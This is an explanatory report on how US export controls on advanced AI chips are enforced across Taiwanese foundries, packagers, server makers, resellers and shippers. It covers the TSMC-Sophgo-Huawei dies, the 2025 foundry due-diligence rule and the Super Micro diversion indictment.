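# Enforcing US export controls on AI chips through Taiwan, server makers and shipping companies

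## How an AI chip travels from factory to data centre, and how far US law follows it

Under US export controls on AI chips, anyone who wants to send the most powerful AI processors, or computers containing them, to China must first get a licence from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times, most recently in November 2026. The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists dangers including better weapons, cyber-espionage and automated disinformation.

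AI chips rarely start their journey in the United States. Taiwanese factories make most of them, firms in several countries build them into servers, and traders in still more countries sell and ship the servers. Some controlled items are diverted along the way, meaning that someone sends them to a user or country other than the one on the papers, often through a third country, known as a transit country. Whether the United States can prevent diversion depends partly on what its law covers and partly on who is willing to enforce that law where the goods are.

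### Design, fabrication and packaging

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs AI chips but has no factories to make them. For the H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, it sent the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers in Taiwan. Each processor die measures 814 square millimetres and holds about 80 billion transistors. TSMC's production lines use lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and deposition, etching and inspection tools from several suppliers, including the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The use of US tools is one reason US export law can apply to chips made in Taiwan.

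After wafer fabrication, a manufacturer packages each die into a usable chip by joining it to stacks of high-speed memory, which for the H100 came mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC does much of this packaging itself in Taiwan, where it has most of its capacity for the process. Specialist companies that package and test chips for others, known as OSATs (for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do some of it; ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are two of the largest. TSMC has also begun to make wafers for Nvidia in Arizona, though for a later generation of chip.

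During these months the chips pass through other companies' buildings but usually remain Nvidia's property, since Nvidia pays for the wafers and packaging. Nvidia doesn't normally need a licence to have the work done in Taiwan, because BIS doesn't require one for that destination. But BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how the foundry and the packager must check what they are making, and for whom.

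### Servers, middlemen and freight

Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the packaged chips on modules, then mount the modules on a shared board, eight to a board. A server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and fans to make an AI server, a complete computer usually built around eight of these chips. Nvidia's own version, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kilograms and can draw a little over 10 kilowatts. The power figure is useful to a seller who doubts a customer, because an order for hundreds of these machines is suspicious if the buyer's building is wired for an office.

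Taiwanese firms take part in this trade in two ways. Some build servers to order for a US company, which designs or specifies the machine and takes the whole output. Others sell under their own brand. On 17 November 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry responded to the new US rule with the first arrangement in mind. It explained that Taiwan's semiconductor and AI server companies mainly manufacture to customers' orders, so where an export falls under the rule, the US customer that placed the order applies to BIS for the licence. The Taiwanese news site UDN carried the statement in *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). The ministry also promised to brief companies on the US changes and to keep cooperating with Washington against illegal transshipment.

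The ministry's description of who applies for the licence is accurate for much of the trade, but it fits less well for a company like Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker with its own brand of servers. If Gigabyte sells to a reseller in Southeast Asia, the transaction may involve no US customer. The EAR allow either a US or a foreign party to apply for a licence to move goods between two foreign countries, so the division of labour that the ministry described is a commercial habit. The Taiwanese company is still liable if it ships without a required licence.

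*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways customers get servers. They buy directly from Nvidia, from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), or from resellers. Distributors buy from the manufacturer and supply the resellers. The three dominant distributors are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. There are many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world. A server may therefore have three or four owners before anyone switches it on, and each owner knows its own buyer much better than the buyer after that.

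A reseller may not look like a technology company. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people, alleging that they used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy controlled chips for China. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the company had no legitimate part in the chip business, and the indictment describes fake contracts that made the chips' users appear to be in Malaysia and Thailand.

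Once a sale is complete, a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs papers for a shipper, books the flight or the container. The EAR forbid anyone, including carriers and forwarders, to transport an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its forwarder must file shipment details electronically before departure. BIS and US customs can read the filing, but it contains only what the filer declared. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors allege that a network replaced the manufacturer's labels on chips in US warehouses with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". One defendant has pleaded guilty.

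A server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia generates no US export filing. Taiwanese and Malaysian customs hold the declarations, the airline has the air waybill, and the destination warehouse has the receiving record. A data-centre operator then installs the server. The operator may own it or only supply space and electricity to a tenant, who may rent out the computing power to someone in another country.

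### Which chips the controls cover

Every item on the US control list has a classification number. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The main test in 3A090 is a score called total processing performance (TPP). Its formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step in running a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved.

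The H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 990 trillion operations. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in paragraph .a of 3A090. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which many values are zero, but only the ordinary rate counts under the EAR.

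A chip can also be controlled because of its performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area of its die in square millimetres. The H100's is about 19. Paragraph .a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power from more small, advanced chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. Paragraph .b covers a band of weaker chips. A controlled AI chip is one that meets these thresholds, and sending it to China requires a licence.

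The thresholds have moved because Nvidia designed around them. The October 2022 rule combined processing power with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph with the simpler .a and .b. Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 that applied to chips of its kind. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

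TPP also measures quantities of computing power. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. TechCrunch, whose reporting appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), put that at about 750 H100s. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, which matches the calculation above after rounding.

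A server falls under 4A090 if it contains even one chip above the limit, so the scores of its chips do not need to be added together. Some chips and servers are classified mainly under other entries on the list, often because they contain encryption. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in .z to nine of those entries so that the controls would still cover these products.

### How US law attaches to a chip made in Taiwan

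The EAR apply to three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, such as when one company in Malaysia sells a server to another. An item that is "subject to the EAR" remains so through all three, however many owners it has had.

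US law usually reaches a chip that has never been in the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad with US technology under the EAR. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule for different purposes, and the advanced computing version has a test for the product and a test for the destination.

A chip of a controlled type can meet the product test in two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as US chip-design software. Or the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, may be the direct product of listed US technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. So one essential American machine on a Taiwanese production line is enough, regardless of who owns the factory or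 how many of the other machines are Dutch or Japanese.

The destination test used to be narrower. The November 2024 version covered goods bound for particular groups of countries, and goods bound anywhere in the world for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 replaced this with goods "destined to any location worldwide". BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. An H100-class chip from a Taiwanese factory is now subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

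Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its classification, the country, the user and the use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's guide, sets out the requirements since 19 November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For a server full of H100s, the requirements are roughly as follows.

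| Movement | Term in the EAR | Is a licence necessary? | Who would normally apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Malaysia | Export | Yes, since 19 November 2026, unless the user or its parent has US headquarters | The US seller |
| Taiwan to Malaysia | Reexport | Same as above | The US customer that ordered the server, or the Taiwanese seller |
| Taiwan to Germany | Reexport | Only if a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country is the user or rents large amounts of the computing power | The US customer that ordered the server, or the Taiwanese seller |
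| One company in Malaysia to another | In-country transfer | Yes, since 19 November 2026, with the same exception for US companies | The Malaysian seller |
| Malaysia to China | Reexport | Yes, since October 2022 | The Malaysian seller |

Until that date, a distributor could send controlled servers to Malaysia or Singapore without applying to BIS for a licence, as long as it did not know that the buyer was acting for a Chinese company. Often no licence was required until the last leg of the journey, when the smuggler was the one who should have applied.

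The meaning of "for an entity" with headquarters in China is disputed. BIS stated in November 2026 that the phrase had always covered more than the company that receives the goods. On its reading, the phrase also covers a server that a Chinese company buys through someone else, and a server in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS invited companies that had read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about such past deployments contestable.

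### Who answers for a resale

Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so BIS can fine a company for shipping a controlled server to China without a licence, without proving that anyone at the company knew the server was controlled or meant to break the law. The maximum fine for each violation is either a fixed sum, set at $300,000 in the 2018 statute and since raised with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is almost always greater, so an unlicensed shipment worth $10 million exposes the shipper to a fine of up to $20 million. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, in which it must prove that the defendant acted wilfully and can seek up to 20 years in prison.

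Strict liability applies only to a company that itself makes an unlicensed shipment. If a manufacturer lawfully sells to a reseller in Singapore and the reseller sends the machines on to Shenzhen, the reseller has broken US law. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are liable for the resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the goods.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. Red flags are warning signs in a transaction that oblige the seller to ask further questions. A seller who gets a satisfactory answer may go ahead, but one who avoids information to stay ignorant, which BIS's guidance calls self-blinding, is not protected.

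The August 2025 complaint against two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company, gives typical examples of such signs. Prosecutors allege that the company declared controlled chips as EAR99, the residual category for low-technology goods, and sold to firms with no history of using such chips and nowhere to run them. It allegedly named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients and took payment from companies that received nothing. Its founders had set it up 20 days after the licence requirement began. Noticing these signs does not require police powers, and a supplier or bank could have seen several of them.

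Still, the duty to ask works only if customers answer truthfully. Avellar and Grunewald warn that traders can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect document checks alone to catch only violators of low to moderate sophistication. The seller also stands to lose the sale if the answers raise concerns. In November 2026 BIS raised the standard for data centres, and an exporter must now obtain information about the centre's own customer checks. Lawyers describe the effect of a refusal differently, but on either account the exporter can no longer ignore it. Holland & Knight write that BIS will presume the exporter has knowledge, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

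### Law abroad, police at home

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state has wide freedom to apply its law to persons and acts outside its territory, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The foreign direct product rule relies on that freedom to regulate conduct abroad. However, a BIS agent who suspects that a warehouse outside Kuala Lumpur holds servers bound for China cannot search it without Malaysia's permission.

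US agents need the consent of the host government and the cooperation of the company to carry out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the papers say. They need the same to examine the company's records. Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracking a chip after a foreign company has bought it may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to that company's records and perhaps its premises. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume an ability to verify the user after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

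Arrest abroad also depends on local authorities. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. It has treaties with Malaysia and Singapore, but their courts and governments decide whether to extradite, and the conduct generally must also be a crime under local law. A Taiwanese businessman indicted by a US grand jury can remain free in Taiwan as long as Taiwan does not prosecute him under its own laws.

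On its own, BIS can fine a foreign firm, put it on the Entity List (a register of parties to which exports need a special licence) or bar it from dealing in US goods altogether. Being cut off from US goods would be ruinous for TSMC or Foxconn, so such companies have every reason to comply. But a trading company registered last month for three shipments has little to lose, and its owner can register another.

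Friendly governments don't always cooperate with US controls, either. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of US companies. Britain and France directed firms on their territory to honour their contracts regardless, and Washington lifted the measures within five months. No government has ordered its companies to defy the AI chip controls. The milder risk is that a government does nothing about evasion. In the November 2026 rule, BIS undertakes to watch for countries that tolerate it, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system among the possible consequences.

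## TSMC, Huawei and the rule on who may package a chip

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors, used to be one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. In 2024 TSMC dies turned up in Huawei's leading AI processor anyway, apparently through another Chinese company. Three months later BIS issued a rule that bars foundries and packaging companies from relying on a customer's word alone that a chip is below the US limits.

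### TSMC dies in a Huawei processor

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported this on 22 October, citing anonymous people who knew of the teardown because TechInsights had not published it. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024. Many analysts had assumed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the processor. Bloomberg Law took the discovery as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips reliably.

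A TSMC die in a Huawei product doesn't prove a violation, since TSMC supplied Huawei legally until 2020 and Huawei had stockpiled chips. The evidence for a later sale was a match with a chip TSMC had made for another customer. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) cites reports by Reuters and the Financial Times, published the same day as the Bloomberg report, that TSMC had told US officials about a customer's possible attempt to get round the controls. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (The Japan Times, 2025).

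TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Sophgo said that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. US authorities have not published evidence of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, so that account rests on the physical match and unnamed sources.

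TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the teardown, according to a Reuters article in Claims Journal (2025). In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers certain AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

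Nobody has published an official count of the dies. Government officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the US research organisation RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two 910B dies in one package, so 2 to 3 million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors, minus those lost to packaging defects. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in the 910C too. TSMC replied that they appeared to be the same dies as in the earlier teardown and that it no longer made them.

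### What TSMC might have to pay

In April 2025 two people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS had taken no official action against TSMC at that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. BIS usually begins such cases with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and values of the alleged violations, and the company has 30 days to respond.

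The fine can't exceed twice the value of the shipments, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in unlicensed sales. BIS doesn't always impose the maximum. In 2023 Seagate, a US maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million, for shipping about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary without licences, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). On these two precedents, TSMC might pay between about $140 million and $1 billion for $500 million of illegal sales.

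By February 2026, BIS had not announced any fine against TSMC. That month, BIS (2026) called its settlement with Applied Materials the second-highest penalty in its history, behind Seagate's, so it can't have imposed a billion-dollar penalty on TSMC before then.

TSMC could be liable even if it didn't know the chips were for Huawei. Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. If he is right that the die itself was controlled, TSMC needed a licence to send it to Sophgo, and civil liability for shipping without one is strict. Sophgo's alleged deception and TSMC's decision to go to the US government would then bear on the size of the fine.

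### What a foundry can see, and what a packager can see

A chip designer sends the foundry a layout file, usually in a format called GDS, which records the shapes to print on each layer of the wafer. The foundry can use this file to measure the die and estimate the number of transistors. An engineer might also recognise in the layout the repeated blocks of multipliers typical of an AI processor. But the file doesn't include the buyer's name, nor does it include the chip's clock speed or the number of dies that will share a package, which both affect total processing performance (TPP).

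BIS describes two further obstacles in its January 2025 rule. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential design file, and a foundry that is allowed to may still find it hard to work out the chip's performance. BIS's account is more forgiving than Heim's, but it describes foundry work in general rather than the Sophgo order.

The earlier safeguard was a red flag that BIS introduced in October 2023. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the foundry had to assume that a licence was probably needed and ask more questions. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and hire an OSAT to build it into a more powerful package, which the foundry would never see.

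The packager knows the final number of transistors and whether the chip has the memory that AI work requires, because it joins the logic dies to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of connections to the processor. AI processors need it because they move huge amounts of data in and out of memory, while phones and ordinary computers use cheaper kinds. The packager doesn't necessarily know the final user, since it sends the finished chips wherever its customer asks.

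### The foundry rule of January 2025

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers what BIS calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", meaning logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that are not flat. These include phone processors, network chips and bitcoin-mining chips as well as AI processors.

When a foundry or an OSAT wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the paragraph for the most powerful AI chips, and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Unless the company rebuts the presumption, it must follow every licence requirement that applies to a chip like the H100. The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else in the chain, or to complete servers, so it mainly affects the foundry's shipments to designers and packagers. BIS wrote the rule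 to work with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, the presumption mattered mostly for shipments to China and other destinations covered by older controls.

A foundry or OSAT can rebut the presumption by any one of three routes.

**A trusted designer.** The company may rely on an approved or authorised designer's datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. Approved designers have been vetted by the US government. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek. It also included Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips. Authorised designers have not been vetted, but have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly made up of US allies. They must not be located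 in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or have a parent company based there, and they must agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

A foundry that packages the die itself, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, may rely on its own count of the transistors in the finished product.

An OSAT on BIS's approved list may supply the same count. The first list had 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Powertech, Samsung and Intel.

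For both packaging routes, the count must be below a limit that depends on the year of shipment and whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure in the rule |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The packager adds up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the package. It may estimate each die's count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. This estimate is usually too high, because few designs fill the whole die at the maximum density, so a chip whose estimate is under the limit is safe. In a close case, the packager may use design software to count the transistors in the GDS file.

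Foundries also have to report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. The first report, due by 31 May 2025, covered the three months to the end of April. Each report lists the designer, products and quantities. It also includes a vetting form covering whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on US restriction lists, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must resolve any red flag before it ships. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, far fewer than the designers and OSATs they work with.

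BIS originally planned to restrict authorised status after 13 April 2026 to designers that had applied for approval, and they would keep it for only 180 days from the application. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026.

### One die in two packages

Suppose that a small European designer, which is neither approved nor authorised, orders a die of 300 square millimetres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. This process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the estimate is

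300 × 91 million = 27.3 billion transistors.

The designer has ASE package each die separately in Taiwan. ASE certifies that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This rebuts the presumption, so TSMC can ship the dies without treating them as AI chips. At that transistor count, the chip would pass even if it had HBM.

Suppose the same designer asks ASE to put two of these dies in each package, with HBM. The total is 54.6 billion transistors, so ASE can't give the certificate and the presumption stands, even though TSMC prints identical wafers for both products. If the designer sent the dies to a packager that wasn't on the list, the presumption would stand even for the single-die chip, because nobody whose count BIS accepts would have seen the finished product.

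A failed chip isn't necessarily an AI processor. The two-die product could be a large network switch with little capacity for AI arithmetic. Its designer could apply for approval and then certify the TPP itself, or the company shipping the chip could apply for a licence.

On the facts Reuters reported, Sophgo would have failed to meet the rule. A company headquartered in China can't be an approved or authorised designer, so Sophgo could only have used the packaging routes, and a trusted packager would have had to count the transistors in a finished Ascend processor. Sophgo could still have lied to TSMC about the chip's purpose, but the lie alone would no longer have got the dies shipped.

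### Why the packaging is in Taiwan

Nvidia's AI processors use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC mounts the logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring that connects them, and then fixes the assembly to a larger, board-like substrate. The interposer is often silicon, and TSMC makes silicon interposers on wafers with the same kinds of machines it uses for chips. Conventional packaging companies didn't have such production lines, and TSMC spent more than a decade refining the process near its Taiwanese fabs.

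Customers also have a financial reason to have one company do both steps. If a package fails, the customer loses good logic dies and several expensive stacks of memory, and it can be hard to tell which supplier caused the fault. When demand for AI chips jumped in 2023, TSMC therefore expanded at sites in Taiwan where it already had engineers and suppliers. ASE, which took some of the overflow, also does much of its advanced packaging in Taiwan.

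TSMC's factory in Phoenix, Arizona, began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell generation made there. TSMC had no CoWoS packaging line in the United States, so it had to send wafers for such processors to Taiwan. The chip is a US-made item, so it is subject to the EAR even without the foreign direct product rule.

The US is adding packaging capacity, but little of it will matter before 2028. Amkor broke ground on a large packaging complex in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC promised two packaging plants in Arizona as part of the expansion it announced in March 2025. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses its own processes, so a designer would have to redesign a chip's package to move it there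 from CoWoS. The memory will still come mostly from South Korea, although SK Hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana in 2028.

Packaging chips in Arizona would put another set of records and premises within reach of US subpoenas and search warrants. Shipping the finished chips to a server factory abroad would also generate a US export filing. The gain would be limited because many of the chips would go straight to Taiwan or Mexico for assembly into servers, and smugglers have usually bought complete servers or modules further down the supply chain. US packaging wouldn't have stopped the Sophgo order, because TSMC made those dies in Taiwan and the designer decided where they went.

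### Objections to the rule

Chinese companies that design chips for phones, cars or networks can reasonably complain that BIS treats their products as AI processors until somebody else vouches for them. They can't become approved or authorised designers, however good their record. In February 2025 the Asian trade press reported that TSMC had told Chinese customers it would suspend shipments of chips at 16 nanometres and below unless a packager on the BIS list handled them. Designers that had used Chinese packagers had to move the work, pay for new tests and wait for space on the new packager's production line.

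The answer at the time was that an ordinary product could still get through. In May 2025 Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, launched a phone processor made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process with 19 billion transistors, well under the limit. That answer is weaker now, because in November 2026 BIS withdrew the packaging routes for designers with ties to China and a number of other countries. BIS distrusts the Chinese firms as a class because the authorities there could press them to give a foundry false information. An honest company cannot rebut this argument, because it concerns what the company might have to do under pressure.

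Small designers elsewhere may struggle to apply for approval. A company must give BIS details of its ownership, its planned chips and any links to governments or armed forces, and agree to let US officials inspect its premises. That is routine for Nvidia, but a start-up may have no export lawyer. Companies based outside the favoured countries are worse off. Holland & Knight notes that designers of advanced chips based in Israel can't qualify as authorised. It expects immediate disruption for designers without approval.

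BIS replies that designers in Taiwan and the favoured countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business can continue without a licence. It says a failed application does not create a new licence requirement or count against later applications. The eight-month extension gave designers more time to apply, but also prolonged the period in which firms without US vetting could vouch for their own chips.

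Critics on the other side can object that BIS still relies on companies' promises. An authorised designer could be a front with hidden Chinese backing, and a vetting form depends partly on what the designer tells the foundry. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had also cut off PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, over similar concerns. Singapore isn't among the places whose designers can be authorised, but a front could register somewhere that is. The packaging routes also leave a gap, because BIS requires a foundry to do the packaging outside China but the wording for approved OSATs contains no such condition, and Amkor has a large factory in Shanghai.

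Even so, the new promises are more reliable than Sophgo's. TSMC and ASE can check the number of dies in a package themselves, and if they lied, they would risk their place on the list, their access to US equipment and their largest customers. BIS can suspend or revoke approval, and approved companies must keep records and accept inspections.

A harder problem is that transistor count is only a rough guide to computing power. If a designer could shrink the H100 and keep its ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, still above the 4,800 threshold. In practice its TPP would be somewhat lower, because circuits for memory and communication take up a larger share of a small die. The cruder estimate based on die area would probably put the chip over the transistor limit, but a packager counting the actual transistors might approve it, even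 with HBM.

BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limits would be an advanced AI processor. Rebutting the presumption doesn't change a chip's classification, so a chip whose real TPP is above the threshold still needs a licence for China, and a foundry or packager that ships it without one can be liable. But to discover that a chip was misclassified, BIS would need its real performance figures, which the rule doesn't require an approved packager to measure.

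## Super Micro and the Southeast Asian buyer

TSMC could say that Sophgo had misled it about what a chip was for. A server maker chooses the chips itself, so it knows what it is selling, but it may not know where the servers will end up. *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, a criminal case that prosecutors in Manhattan made public on 19 March 2026, concerns AI servers sold by Super Micro Computer (also written Supermicro) of San Jose, California. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them and allegedly passed many to customers in China. Prosecutors have charged three people who worked for Super Micro, but not the company itself, and allege that the three helped the buyer deceive Super Micro's export-control staff.

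The most senior of them is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw gave up all his posts in 2018 after an internal inquiry related to the company's accounts. He returned as an adviser in 2021, rejoined the board in December 2023, and was senior vice president for business development when he was arrested. Prosecutors say Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager in the Taiwan office, while Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager there. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer", has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so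 prosecutors' claims about those two remain allegations.

### The route and the sums

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, describes the route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of the Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, to order servers from Super Micro as though Company-1 would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. Company-1 then used a shipping company to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked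 employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

On paper, only the last leg, into China, needed a licence, because the sales came before BIS extended the requirement to much of Southeast Asia in November 2026. Whether Super Micro could ship therefore depended on the end user it had on file. If Liaw and Chang knew that the real users were in China, the exports needed a licence from the start, and neither they nor the company had one.

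Company-1's purchases grew very quickly. In the financial year that ended in June 2024, it was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer worldwide, with purchases of $99.7 million, according to Fortune (2026). If its total reached $2.5 billion by the end of 2025, it bought about $2.4 billion of that in the 18 months after June 2024. According to The Wire China (2026), the alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

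The $2.5 billion is the total Company-1 bought. The Justice Department's release gives only one figure for diverted servers, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, or a fifth of the total in about three weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the hurry. It was due to extend the licence requirement to Southeast Asia that May, though BIS never enforced it. Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The texts suggest that Liaw expected a licence application to be a harder obstacle than Super Micro's existing checks.

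### How each check allegedly failed

Before a controlled server could ship, Super Micro's export compliance team wanted evidence of who would use it. Prosecutors allege that the defendants, including two Super Micro managers, worked with executives at Company-1 to produce false documents and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user, and that they coordinated their answers to the compliance team on encrypted messaging apps.

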